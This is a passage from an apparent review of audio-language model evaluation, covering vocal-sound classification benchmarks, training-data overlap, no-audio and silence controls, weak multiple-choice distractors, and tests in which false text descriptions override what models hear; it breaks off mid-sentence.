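Kimi-Audio's developers trained it on 19 hours of VocalSound, going through the data four times, compared with twice for most other datasets. The full dataset lasts about 24 hours and its training set about 18, so they probably left out the test clips. Qwen-Audio's developers also trained their model to classify vocal sounds. They don't name the dataset, but they say they excluded the test sets of every benchmark they used. Qwen-Audio's two successors were probably trained on similar data, which would explain why all three models score within about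 a point of each other.

The test was fair in that the models had not trained on the test clips. The scores are also real evidence of hearing, because VocalSound has equal numbers of each sound and the sound in a clip can't be inferred from the question's wording. But a model trained on thousands of clips from the same source has learned the six label names and how paid volunteers perform those sounds, as the small network had. On 3,594 test clips, the network made about 340 errors and Kimi-Audio about 185. That is a solid improvement, but it doesn't show that Kimi-Audio would recognise a real sneeze in a noisy office.

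Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Step-Audio-chat may be bad at hearing the sounds, or it may never have learned to answer with these labels. A model can also answer wrongly even when its encoder has captured the sound, as Jo and colleagues found with their small models.

Kimi-Audio also scored 93.9 per cent on a second dataset, Nonspeech7k. *OMCAT* (2024) lists its seven classes as breathing, coughing, crying, laughing, screaming, sneezing and yawning. Nonspeech7k is also in the model's training data, again with four passes, so it doesn't provide an independent test.

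### Finding a cough among other sounds

Gong and colleagues' second experiment was closer to ordinary use. They had the same type of network pick out laughs, sighs, coughs and sneezes from FSD50K, a collection of 51,197 clips covering 200 kinds of sound. Only about 3 per cent of the training clips contained any of these four sounds.

They measured success by average precision. For coughs, this means sorting all the test clips from highest to lowest by the network's "cough" score, calculating the share of real coughs among the clips up to and including each real cough, and averaging those shares. A perfect order gives 1, and a random order gives roughly the share of coughs in the collection. Across the four sounds here, a random order would score about 0.01 on average.

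| Training data | Laugh | Sigh | Cough | Sneeze | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD50K only | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| FSD50K and VocalSound | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The improvement supports training on acted sounds. Training on acted coughs nearly doubled the score for coughs in real recordings from a separate source, so acted and real coughs must have a good deal in common. Sighs improved less and remained the hardest to recognise, perhaps because they are quiet and people exaggerate them when acting.

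The figures of 90.5 per cent and 0.59 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Much of the difficulty comes from how rare the sounds are. Suppose a collection of 10,000 clips contains 100 coughs, and a classifier finds 90 of them and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the other clips. It reports 288 coughs, of which 198 are something else. The same classifier would score very well on a multiple-choice test in which every clip contains one of the listed sounds.

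### Coughs in the middle of a sentence

A model given an isolated clip can also assume that there is a sound to name. In ordinary speech, a listener has to notice the cough, separate it from the words and work out where it occurs. *WESR* (2026) tests this by having models transcribe speech and mark each vocal sound where it occurs, as in "Thanks [cough] for the two days off". *NVV-Locator* (Cao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and looks for the start and end of each sound, using 26 categories, some of which, such as "shh" and "uhm", are almost words.

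Recent work suggests that recognising vocal sounds in speech is harder than naming isolated clips. *The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026* (2026), a report on a competition in Mandarin and English, found that breaths and gasps remained difficult for the ten systems it reviewed. Getting better at recognising vocal sounds could also make a system worse at transcribing words, which a test with isolated clips would not reveal.

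*SCENEBench* shows how much answer options can help a model. Its background test lays a sound from the ESC-50 collection, which includes coughs, laughs and sneezes, over speech. When the researchers asked for a description of the recording, Audio Flamingo 3 mentioned a background sound in 20.6 per cent of cases. After a direct question about the background, it had named the right sound in 32.8 per cent, and with four options to choose from, it was right in 74.2 per cent. *SCENEBench* doesn't give separate results for vocal sounds, but a model that often leaves background sounds out of its descriptions may well leave out coughs too.

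Natural speech also makes the labels less clear. *Xing-Audio-NVVASR* (2026) warns annotators that coughing and throat clearing are easily confused, and tells them to label a long breath out as a sigh only if it sounds expressive. *WESR* puts coughs and throat clearing in one broad category, and sighs and ordinary breathing in another. VocalSound avoids most of the ambiguity by telling people which sound to make, so the label records what they intended. A listener might still disagree with the label, and a model that misclassifies a throat-clearing clip may be making a mistake that people also make.

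### The yawns that Audio Flamingo 3 missed

*SCENEBench*, published in March 2026, also has a test of vocal sounds without speech over them. It has 4,006 clips: 632 coughs, 1,791 cries, 1,133 laughs, 236 sneezes and 214 yawns. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each sound. The last two columns are averages calculated from these figures, the first over all clips and the second with each sound counting equally.

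| Model | Cough | Cry | Laugh | Sneeze | Yawn | All clips | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 95.6 | 90.7 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 72.1 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 87.9 | 80.4 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 74.1 | 69.0 | 97.2 | 79.2 | 86.4 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Gemini | 48.1 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 40.0 |
| DeSTA2 | 26.3 | 11.2 | 64.1 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 27.9 | 22.4 |

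Audio Flamingo 3 ranks first over all clips but third when each sound counts equally, because it got none of the 214 yawns right. Yawns make up 5 per cent of the clips, so this failure barely affects the overall score. *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025), the model's own report, gives 85.9 per cent on Nonspeech7k, the dataset that supplied these five sounds. A model could reach that score while missing every yawn.

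These are old models. GPT-4o, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct and DeSTA2-8B-beta date from 2024, and Audio Flamingo 3 from July 2025. *SCENEBench* calls the Gemini model 1.5 in one place and 2.5 in another, and those versions came out about a year apart. The results are useful examples of how a model can fail, but they are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

#### Scores below chance

The text of *SCENEBench* describes five options and a chance level of 20 per cent. At that level, a model guessing at random would get about 15 to 25 per cent of the yawns right. But the printed prompt lists seven options, including "mumble" and "whisper", which the text leaves out. If the researchers used that prompt, chance is 14.3 per cent, and Gemini's 14.0 per cent on sneezes is about what guessing would produce.

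Audio Flamingo 3's score of zero can't come from guessing in either case. Even with seven options, the probability of missing all 214 yawns by guessing at random is less than one in a hundred trillion, so the model's errors must be systematic. Gemini's 7.5 per cent on yawns and DeSTA2's 3.4 per cent on sneezes are also too low to come from guessing.

The regular behaviour could come from the model mistaking a yawn for another sound, or from a bias against a particular letter, since the printed prompt always puts sneeze at D and yawn at E. Gemini and DeSTA2 did worst on those two sounds, which slightly suggests a letter bias. But Audio Flamingo 3 had no trouble with D, and GPT-4o and Qwen2-Audio had none with E, so the bias would have to differ between models, as López and colleagues found such biases do. Repeating the test with the options shuffled would show which explanation is right.

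Replies that the scorer rejects can also push a score below chance. GPT-4o got only 8.0 per cent right in the four-option background test, where guessing would get 25 per cent. *SCENEBench* counts "unsure" as wrong, so the model may often have declined to choose. Rejected replies probably don't explain the yawn results, because when the researchers examined a sample of errors on vocal sounds, 94 per cent named a different vocal sound and only about 1 per cent named none.

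*SCENEBench* doesn't publish a confusion matrix for these sounds, which would narrow the possible explanations. This is a table with a row for each true sound and a column for each answer, where each cell gives the number of clips. Suppose Audio Flamingo 3 answered "whisper" for 210 yawns and for hardly any other sound. The model would then be separating yawns from everything else but calling them by the wrong name. If its answers for yawns were spread over "cry", "laugh" and "whisper", and clips of other sounds got those answers too, it would be much more likely that the model could not tell yawns from the other sounds. An empty "yawn" column would mean the model never gave that answer for any clip, which would point to a problem with the option.

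#### Where the clips came from

*SCENEBench* doesn't say which part of Nonspeech7k it used. If the dataset's name reflects its size, the 4,006 clips are more than half of it and must include many that developers use for training. Kimi-Audio was not among the five models, but on this test it would probably be tested on clips it had already trained on four times, along with their labels. This is worse than the VocalSound case, where the test clips were at least new to it. Anyone who runs *SCENEBench* on a newer model should first check whether its training data included Nonspeech7k, and leave out any clips it was trained on.

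### Sounds that children make

*ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) brings together 17 datasets, mostly of children's sounds, from heartbeats to classroom speech. Three are directly relevant to vocal sounds. One has ten categories of child-related sound from AudioSet, such as giggling, whimpering and babbling. SpeechMaturity consists of short clips from day-long recordings, labelled as crying, laughing, junk or one of two stages of babble. ReCANVo contains wordless sounds made at home by eight people aged 6 to 23 who speak few or no words. Its labels describe what each sound expressed, such as delight, frustration or a request.

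SpeechMaturity and ReCANVo provide the spontaneous sounds that VocalSound lacks, because nobody recorded in them was performing for a researcher. The scores below are macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each category. A category's F1 combines the share of its clips that the system found with the share of the clips the system assigned to it that were correct.

| System | AudioSet, 10 categories | SpeechMaturity, 5 | ReCANVo, 6 |
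|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, roughly | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Best specialised system | 0.638 | 0.786 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2-Audio, after training | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, after training | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.157 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, no training | not tested | not tested | 0.224 |

Audio Flamingo 3 scored below chance on all three datasets, but this time the reason is known. Feng and colleagues read its replies and found that it often wrote a description when they had asked for a label. One reply said that the clip was of a baby laughing, which may well have been correct but received no credit. The model's scores here are therefore poor evidence of what it can hear.

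Gemini 3.5 Flash is the most recent model in these vocal sound tests, and on ReCANVo it was only slightly better than guessing. Its score ranged from 0.192 to 0.224, depending on the setting that controls how random its replies are. For licensing reasons, Feng and colleagues sent it data from only five datasets, so they did not test how well it tells children's crying from laughing.

The gap between Gemini and the trained Qwen2-Audio probably overstates the difference in what they hear. Feng and colleagues split ReCANVo by recording rather than by person, so the same eight people appear in the training and test data. A trained model could learn that a particular boy's hum means delight. Gemini wasn't trained on his recordings, and a person who didn't know him might do no better. Feng and colleagues don't report how well people do on these clips, and they note that the labels are partly subjective.

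Some labels may depend on differences that can't be heard. In another dataset, the task is to say whether a baby is crying from hunger, loneliness or discomfort. The specialised systems, all trained for the task, scored between 0.300 and 0.333, no better than the 0.333 that guessing would give if the three causes were equally common. An audio-language model could therefore hear the crying clearly and still fail this test.

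## Answering without the recording

A model can hear a baby crying and still fail a test about the cry. It can also sometimes pick the right option from the text alone, without hearing anything. Researchers check for this by removing or replacing the recording and asking the same questions again, though the different ways of doing so don't all measure the same thing.

### Six ways to take the sound away

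| Control | What replaces the full recording | What a score above chance means |
|---|---|---|
| Text backbone | Nothing, and the original text-only model answers | An ordinary language model can answer some questions from the text |
| No audio | Nothing | The audio-language model can answer some questions from the text |
| Silence | A silent track | The same, with the audio input still in use |
| Noise | Random hiss | The same, with a sound that carries no information about the answer |
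| Mismatched recording | The recording from another question | Some answers don't depend on this particular recording |
| Fragment | Part of the right recording | That part, or the text, is enough for some questions |

Comparing the text backbone with the no-audio condition shows how audio training changed the model's guessing. Foo and colleagues found that the training usually improved it. On MMAU, the backbones averaged 37.4 per cent, and the audio-language models built from them averaged 44.6 per cent without recordings.

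Audio training can improve a model's score even without recordings, because it also involves a lot of text from which the model can learn which answers tend to be right. The backbone shared by Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 45.5 per cent on MMAU. Without recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.7 per cent and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9. On MMAR, a benchmark from a different group, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 33.1, slightly below its backbone's 35.3. Several of Audio Flamingo 3's developers also worked on MMAU, so the model may have trained on questions written in a similar style.

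The simplest control is to withhold the audio, but a model may then refuse to answer. The scorer counts a refusal as wrong, so the result can understate how well the model can answer from the text alone. Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) had this problem with text-only models in *Are you really listening?*, so they told the models that they had to guess.

Replacing the recording with silence avoids most refusals because the model still receives audio vectors. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) used 30 seconds of silence for every question, whereas Chen and colleagues matched the length of the original recording. Matching the length matters for grounding because the length rules out some answers. For example, an interval from 9 to 10 seconds can't be right in an 8-second clip.

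Silence and noise are not neutral replacements for a recording, because a model can base its answers on them. If a grounding question comes with a silent track, the correct answer is that the sound never occurs. Silence might also suggest a library, and hiss might sound like rain or an espresso machine.

A mismatched recording keeps the input natural, but it may still fit the original answer, as when two songs both feature an acoustic guitar. With vocal sounds, an experimenter can avoid this by replacing a cough with a sneeze whenever "sneeze" is among the options. A model that uses the audio should then answer "sneeze" and score close to zero, because "cough" is still marked as correct, while a model that relies on the text would keep its score. The phrase swap in AudioGrounding instead kept the recording and changed the phrase.

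Most of these controls remove any spoken words along with everything else, so *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) adds a control that keeps the words. Software transcribes the recording, and a synthetic voice reads the transcript aloud, once as a woman and once as a man. If a model does better with the original recording, the difference must come from something other than the words, apart from any effects of the synthetic speech itself. On questions about a recording as a whole, such as its speaker, emotion or scene, open models scored an average of 9.8 points higher with the original than with the synthetic reading, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27.7 points higher.

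This control would be useful for scene questions, because background speech, such as someone ordering a coffee, can reveal that the scene is a cafe. It would add little for coughs, which usually leave the transcript empty. *GlobeAudio* (2026) makes a similar comparison with written transcripts and reports that Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy fell sharply when it had neither recording nor transcript, although knowledge of the relevant cultures still helped it with some answers.

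### Silence changes answers

Adding a silent track to a question that needs no recording can change a model's answer, so silence is not equivalent to no audio. *When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) tested six models on written questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, adding five seconds of silence, faint noise or an unrelated real sound. Accuracy generally fell a little, and many individual answers changed.

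In one test, a model got 79.15 per cent of the arithmetic questions right both without audio and with silence. Yet 10.2 per cent of its answers changed between the two conditions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Random variation between runs can't explain much of this, because most of the models always chose the most likely next token and should have repeated their answers exactly.

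The effect grew with the length of the silence, up to the 30 seconds that He and colleagues used. Louder noise also did more harm. Silence and noise had similar effects on average, but not on the same questions. When Li and colleagues replaced one with the other, Phi-4-Multimodal's answers changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 15.9 per cent of the general knowledge questions. Larger models were steadier. Telling a model to focus on the useful input helped little, but taking a majority vote over eight answers made the results more stable.

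Two models have been tested both with silence and with no audio on questions about recordings, so the two controls can be roughly compared. On MMAU, each model's two scores are within half a point of each other. Qwen2-Audio scored 38.8 per cent with silence in He and colleagues' test and 38.3 without audio in Foo and colleagues', and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.5 and 48.7. On MMAR the gaps are larger and run in opposite directions. Qwen2-Audio did better with silence (33.1 against 26.0) and Qwen2.5-Omni did worse (32.4 against 41.3). The two groups may have used different prompts and ways of reading replies, so silence did not necessarily cause these gaps. But the result of one control on one model can evidently be off by several points.

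### Eight models without audio

Foo and colleagues left the audio out entirely because of Li and colleagues' findings. They tested eight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on three general benchmarks, MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, in per cent. The "ratio" is no-audio accuracy divided by full accuracy, which Foo and colleagues use to measure how much of its full accuracy a model can reach from the text alone.

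| Benchmark | With recording | No audio | Text backbone | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 65.1 | 45 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 60.5 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 72.1 | 42 |

The wording of MMAU's question about the source of "the moo sound" gives away the answer, but this seems to be the less common problem. From a large set of training questions, He and colleagues collected 313,177 that at least two of three models could answer when given silence instead of the recording. A language model classified 31 per cent of these as answerable from the text itself and the other 69 per cent as requiring general knowledge about which answer was likely. Most of the questions answerable from the text came from a single source dataset, so the split could be quite different elsewhere.

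#### Lucky guesses in the ratio

Foo and colleagues' ratio counts lucky guesses as if they came from the text. Suppose a model learns nothing from the text of a four-option test and scores 50 per cent with the recordings. Without them it will score 25 per cent by guessing, so it appears to keep half of its accuracy. The last column of the table, which is not from Foo and colleagues, corrects for this.

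The correction follows from the earlier formula for accuracy, in which a model hears the answer to a share *h* of the questions, gets a further share *t* from the text and guesses the rest. Let *c* be the chance level. Without a recording *h* is zero, so *t* = (A_none − c)/(1 − c). With the recording, *h* + *t* = (A_full − c)/(1 − c). Dividing one by the other gives

t/(h + t) = (A_none − c)/(A_full − c).

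For MMAU this is 19.6/43.6, or 45 per cent. The corrected figures are still large, but they make MMAR look much less dependent on text than the other two benchmarks, whereas the uncorrected ratios are fairly close together. The correction also widens the differences between models. On MMAU, the ratio for DeSTA-2.5 falls from 43 to 8 per cent, while Audio Flamingo 3's falls only from 81 to 72.

The result depends on the chance level. Foo and colleagues give 25 per cent for MMAR, but He and colleagues give 29.3, which would make sense if some questions have fewer than four options. With the higher figure, MMAR's corrected ratio drops from 29 to 18 per cent.

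Even the corrected ratio measures only what a model could have answered from the text. A model given a recording of a cow may well recognise the cow from its sound, even when the question contains the word "moo". The no-audio condition is therefore good evidence about the questions but weaker evidence about what the model does when it has the recording.

#### Sorting the questions

Foo and colleagues also compared the two conditions question by question. They call a question "text-solvable" if the model was right both times, "audio-needed" if it was right only with the recording, "audio-harmful" if it was right only without it, and "unsolvable" if it was wrong both times. The table shows the average percentage of questions in each category. The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

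| Category | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-solvable | 40 | 26 | 28 |
| Audio-needed | 29 | 30 | 22 |
| Audio-harmful | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Unsolvable | 26 | 35 | 42 |

These names describe one model's results and are weak evidence about the question itself. A person might easily answer an "unsolvable" question by listening. Luck also affects which name a question gets. A model that guessed at random both times would be right only with the recording on 19 per cent of four-option questions, and right only without it on another 19 per cent. Since luck should flip about as many answers in each direction, the audio-harmful share roughly estimates how often answers flip by chance. On MMAU-Pro, subtracting it from the audio-needed share leaves 14 per cent, which is the difference between the model's accuracy with the recording and its accuracy without it.

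#### Sound questions in MMAU and MMAU-Pro

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of question. The "half" column gives the average accuracy when the model received either half of the recording on its own.

| Questions | No audio | Half | Full recording | Gain from full recording (points) | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, MMAU | 47.2 | 68.3 | 72.8 | 25.6 | 333 |
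| Sound, MMAU-Pro | 41.6 | 43.7 | 44.5 | 2.9 | 1,047 |
| Music, MMAU | 47.1 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 18.8 | 334 |
| Speech, MMAU | 39.5 | 57.5 | 67.2 | 27.7 | 333 |
| Speech, MMAU-Pro | 33.0 | 49.6 | 57.6 | 24.7 | 891 |
| Speech, MMAR | 34.9 | 52.7 | 61.9 | 27.0 | 294 |

The sound questions are the closest of these to scenes and vocal sounds. The recording added 25.6 points on MMAU's sound questions but only 2.9 on MMAU-Pro's. Without recordings, models did slightly worse on MMAU-Pro than on MMAU, so the smaller gain doesn't seem to be because MMAU-Pro's questions are easier to answer from the text alone. These eight models apparently couldn't hear, or couldn't use, what the harder MMAU-Pro questions were about. A better model could gain much more from the same recordings.

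MMAU-Pro also has 625 questions without answer options. On these, the models scored slightly higher without the recording (67.9 per cent) than with it (66.0 per cent). Foo and colleagues suggest that the audio can distract the models. That would fit Li and colleagues' results, but the difference is small, and a fairly small language model marked the answers.

### How much of the clip a model needs

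To see whether models need the whole recording, Foo and colleagues cut each clip into two, three, four or five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece separately. They call an audio-needed question "fragment-sufficient" if the model gets it right from at least one piece, and "cross-segment" if the model fails on every piece. Only 3.0 to 4.2 per cent of audio-needed questions were cross-segment, depending on the benchmark. They conclude that short, local cues are nearly always enough.

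This rule is generous because a model with more pieces has more chances to guess right. If it guesses independently among four options for each piece, the probability of at least one correct guess with *N* pieces is 1 − 0.75^*N*.

| Pieces | At least one lucky success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 76% |
| All 14 pieces from the four divisions | 98% |

Foo and colleagues don't say which division, or combination of divisions, produced their figures. If they split each clip into five, lucky guesses would make about three quarters of the questions that need the whole clip seem answerable from one piece, and correcting for this would raise the 4.2 per cent on MMAU to about 18 per cent. If they split each clip into two, the corrected figure would be about 7 per cent. If they counted a success on any of the 14 pieces, guessing alone would leave only 1.8 per cent of questions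 classed as cross-segment, and the measure would be almost uninformative.

These corrections are probably too large, because a model that fails without audio often defaults to one wrong answer and may repeat it for every piece of the clip instead of making a new guess each time. Still, the share of questions that need the whole clip could easily be several times the published share.

The accuracies for half recordings are better evidence, because they average over both halves and give no credit for a second attempt. On MMAU's sound questions, half a recording kept 21.1 of the 25.6 points that the full recording added, or 82 per cent. It kept 93 per cent for music and 65 per cent for speech. So local cues provide most of what the full recording adds, though less for speech, where half a recording will often leave out the words that matter.

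A fragment test would work differently for each of the three tasks. In vocal sound classification, if a cough lies entirely in one piece, the model should have to guess on the others. In scene classification, a steady background such as a bus engine should be audible in every piece. In grounding, the experimenter would have to adjust the correct times for each piece, because a bark at 7 seconds in the full clip comes at 2 seconds in a piece that starts at 5. Some pieces would also contain no target.

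### Improvements that survive silence

Controls can also test what a model gained from further training. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Audio on about 10,400 multiple-choice questions, which raised its accuracy on MMAU by 14.8 points. When they replaced the test recordings with silence, the trained model still beat the original by 11.2 points. Models from other groups behaved similarly. R1-AQA, for example, gained 23.4 points with recordings and 17.2 with silence.

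They then repeated the training with silence in place of every recording. This model can't have learned anything about sound from the training, yet it gained 7.6 points when tested on real recordings. Part of this gain must come from learning to reply with one of the listed options, which Qwen2-Audio often failed to do before training. When the test didn't list answer options, the 14.8-point improvement from the original training shrank to 2.3 points.

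One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a ten-second recording of someone whistling, with four nursery rhymes as options. Before training, a model chose "London Bridge Is Falling Down", and afterwards it correctly chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb". It also chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb" when the track was silent. When they removed the options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", with or without the whistling, as long as the question mentioned a nursery rhyme or children's song.

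This example is less typical than it seems. Chen and colleagues traced 122 MMAU questions that Qwen2-Audio got wrong before training and right afterwards. When given silence instead of the recording, the trained model still got 53 right but failed on the other 69, or 57 per cent. Chen and colleagues stress that only 7 of the 69 stayed correct without the answer options. That is a fair warning about the multiple-choice format, but a model that chooses the right option with the help of a recording is still using the recording. Some of the 69 may be lucky flips of the kind Li and colleagues observed.

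### Text-only models on a music test

The most striking results of this kind come from *MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,187 four-option questions about 644 pieces of music. A language model wrote the questions from human descriptions of the music, and 222 people checked them while listening. Each question has one distractor that is wrong but relevant, one that is true of the music but doesn't answer the question, and one that is neither true nor relevant.

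Weck and colleagues replaced each piece of music with noise or with another piece chosen at random, and expected that a model that used the audio would do significantly worse. Of the five models they tested, only SALMONN and Qwen-Audio did. The other three scored about as well with the wrong input, though two of them had scored poorly even with the right music. MusiLingo scored 21.1 per cent with the right music, which is below chance, so its score had little room to fall.

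Zang and colleagues then gave the questions to 11 text-only models. The best scored 56.4 per cent, and eight scored over 50. Qwen-Audio, the best audio-language model in Weck and colleagues' test, had scored 51.4. The audio-language model OpenMU scored below Llama 3 8B, the text model it was built on. When Zang and colleagues gave audio-language models noise instead of the recordings, most lost little accuracy and stayed well above chance, and one improved.

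The comparison with text-only models isn't quite fair. Zang and colleagues told the text-only models to guess and to think step by step, but took the audio-language models' scores from earlier papers, because their own runs of those models gave lower scores. One reviewer, in comments posted on the conference's page for the paper, asked whether the audio models had been given the same prompt. Even so, a score of 56.4 per cent without music is a serious problem for a music test.

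Weak distractors may account for most of that score. Two of the three don't address the question, so a careful reader can discard them and guess between the remaining two options, which gives 50 per cent. One question asks which instrument begins the piece and offers a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the tune because it isn't an instrument. It then chose the guitar, correctly, because guitars often open folk, rock and pop songs.

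#### Better distractors

Zang and colleagues kept the questions and right answers but replaced the distractors. For each question, the language model DeepSeek-V3 proposed several dozen wrong answers. A small text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, then estimated how likely each option was to be right. Zang and colleagues summarise this in a "perceptual index", the share of the model's probability that goes to the wrong options:

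PI = p(wrong options | question) / p(all options | question).

The index is 0.75 when Qwen gives four options equal probability. The original questions averaged 0.43, so Qwen assigned more than half of its probability, on average, to the right answer without the audio. Zang and colleagues selected the four distractors to which Qwen gave the highest probability, and tested each question four times, leaving out a different distractor each time. The average index rose to 0.86.

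For one question, about what provides the rhythmic foundation, the right answer is "quick drumming rhythm". The old distractors were vocal harmonies, soulful melody and lyrical depth, none of which could provide a rhythm. The new ones include a walking bass line and a tambourine shuffle. On the revised test, text-only models fell to around chance, and so did audio-language models when given noise. Qwen2-Audio remained well above chance with the real music, so its score is now much better evidence that it hears the music.

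The revision also has problems. An index of 0.86 means that Qwen assigns the right answer a probability of only 14 per cent, less than the 25 per cent expected by chance. A model could therefore, in principle, learn to pick the option that looks least likely. DeepSeek wrote the new distractors from a written description of the piece, so some may be true of the music. The revision also can't fix bad questions. Zang and colleagues found one about who the primary vocalist is, with "Male" marked as the right answer. When they had a language model check all 1,187 question and answer pairs, it flagged 201, although some of its objections were wrong.

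Human experts can look for weak distractors too. *PianoBench* (2026) describes a newer music benchmark, HumMusQA, for which experts wrote the questions and then tried to answer them blind. Other groups filter out questions that text-only models can solve, as the organisers did for the challenge in *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026).

### The same controls on the three tasks

Nobody seems to have published a full set of these controls for grounding, scenes and vocal sounds. Peng and colleagues come closest. They tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13,707 questions from six benchmarks, including AIR-Bench, and in one of their five conditions the models were given only the question and options. Some of the questions were about scenes, but the main results are averages over broad groups of tasks, so scenes are combined with speakers and emotions.

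A model given AIR-Bench's vocal sound and scene questions without the audio would probably score about 25 per cent, because the wrong options are random labels from nearly balanced datasets. On the 985 vocal sound questions, a score between 22 and 28 per cent would be consistent with guessing. If the score is 25 per cent, then Qwen-Audio's 84.9 per cent on those questions implies that it answered about 80 per cent of them from the audio and guessed the rest. A much higher score without audio would point to a fault in the questions, such as a failed shuffle.

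Grounding is less predictable, because a language model invented the incorrect intervals offered as answers. Training questions from He and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Of these, 33,320 concern the timing or order of sounds, and another language model wrote them from human annotations. Given silence instead of the recordings, three audio-language models answered 31.2 to 35.4 per cent of the timing and order questions correctly, compared with 48.3 to 65.2 per cent of the whole collection. After allowing for guessing, the models could answer roughly 8 to 14 per cent of the timing and order questions from the text alone.

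Written options about time can therefore be fairly hard to guess, which makes NExT-GPT's 62.2 per cent on AIR-Bench's grounding questions look even stranger. But He and colleagues told their question writer to keep times in the options at least a set number of seconds apart and to make sure that nobody could answer without listening. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 only for distractors that resembled the right answer, so AIR-Bench's intervals may be easier to guess without the audio.

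When a model has to write the times itself, as in the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, removing the recording isn't enough, because many models would refuse to answer and a refusal scores zero. The blind baseline suggested earlier, a guess from the query and the recording's length, would need a prompt that requires an answer.

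## When the words and the sound disagree

A conflict test gives a model text and sound that point to different answers, so its choice shows which one it followed. Testing the model without the recording shows which questions it can answer from text, but not what it does when it has both.

Suppose a model is given a clip of a man coughing and must choose from the six VocalSound labels. Above the question, the experimenter adds a description: "The sound in this recording is laughter." If the model answers "cough", it has followed the sound. If it answers "laughter", it has probably followed the description, but it might also have mistaken the cough for a laugh, or might favour the word "laughter" in general. If it answers "sneeze", it has followed neither the sound nor the description.

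To settle this, the experimenter also asks about the clip with no description. If the model answers "cough" without the description and "laughter" with it, the description changed the answer. The experimenter also tests the reverse case, a laugh described as a cough, and tries an irrelevant description, such as one about a passing train, to check whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

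### False descriptions beside the recording

*When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) ran this kind of test on seven models with 3,000 items. The items covered everyday sounds, emotions in speech, and coughs and laughs from VocalSound. GPT-4o used each item's question and answer to write one true and one false description. The irrelevant descriptions were captions of other recordings. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the description might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant.

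The table gives accuracy on the vocal sounds, in per cent.

| Model | No description | True | False | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 85.4 | 99.8 | 11.8 | 85.7 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 65.2 | 98.4 | 7.1 | 49.7 |
| SALMONN-7B | 60.5 | 89.6 | 25.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen-Audio | 60.1 | 79.5 | 3.0 | 45.3 |
| SALMONN-13B | 48.8 | 65.3 | 24.4 | 42.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.0 | 98.8 | 1.3 | 25.3 |
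| Gazelle | 18.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 16.9 |

Qwen2-Audio is the clearest case. It recognised most of the sounds without a description, and irrelevant text did not lower its accuracy, but a false description turned 86.2 per cent of its right answers into wrong ones. The printed formula for this rate divides by all items, but the published figures only add up if the divisor is the number of originally right answers. Gazelle's zero means much less, because without a description it scored barely above the chance level of 16.7 per cent and so showed almost no ability to recognise the sounds in the first place.

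The models leaned towards the text more strongly on the other tasks. On questions about everyday sounds, a false description cut Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 87.5 to 1.5 per cent. On emotion questions, three of the seven models never gave the right answer when the description was false, although none had exceeded 50 per cent without one. Size helped only a little. Across three versions of Audio Flamingo 2, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the share of right answers lost on everyday sounds fell from 66 to 59 per cent.

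Instructions hardly helped either. Wang, Deng and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio to think step by step, to prioritise the audio, or to beware of its tendency to trust text. None of these instructions raised its accuracy on vocal sounds above 12.1 per cent when the descriptions were false. On everyday sounds, the warning about trusting text did best, but the paper reports its result as 17.4 per cent in one place and 6.9 per cent in another.

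Further training did more. After training on 1,000 conflicting items about everyday sounds and emotions, the model scored 42.1 per cent on everyday sounds and 43.8 per cent on emotions when the descriptions were false. Its accuracy on emotions with true descriptions fell from 100 to 60.6 per cent, but this drop is less serious than it looks because the model had scored 100 by copying the description. The improvement mostly did not carry over to vocal sounds, which were not in the training. Accuracy on them with false descriptions rose only to 17.7 per cent, even though the same model could recognise the sounds, scoring 92.1 per cent with irrelevant descriptions.

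### A transcript that contradicts the speaker

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested conflict over what a speaker said. Each of 57,602 items pairs a short recorded sentence, in one of eight languages, with a transcript in which a single element differs. The speaker might say "three cats" where the transcript has "five cats". The model chooses between the two versions, and the prompt tells it that the transcript may be wrong and that it should answer from what it hears. The measure is the text dominance ratio,

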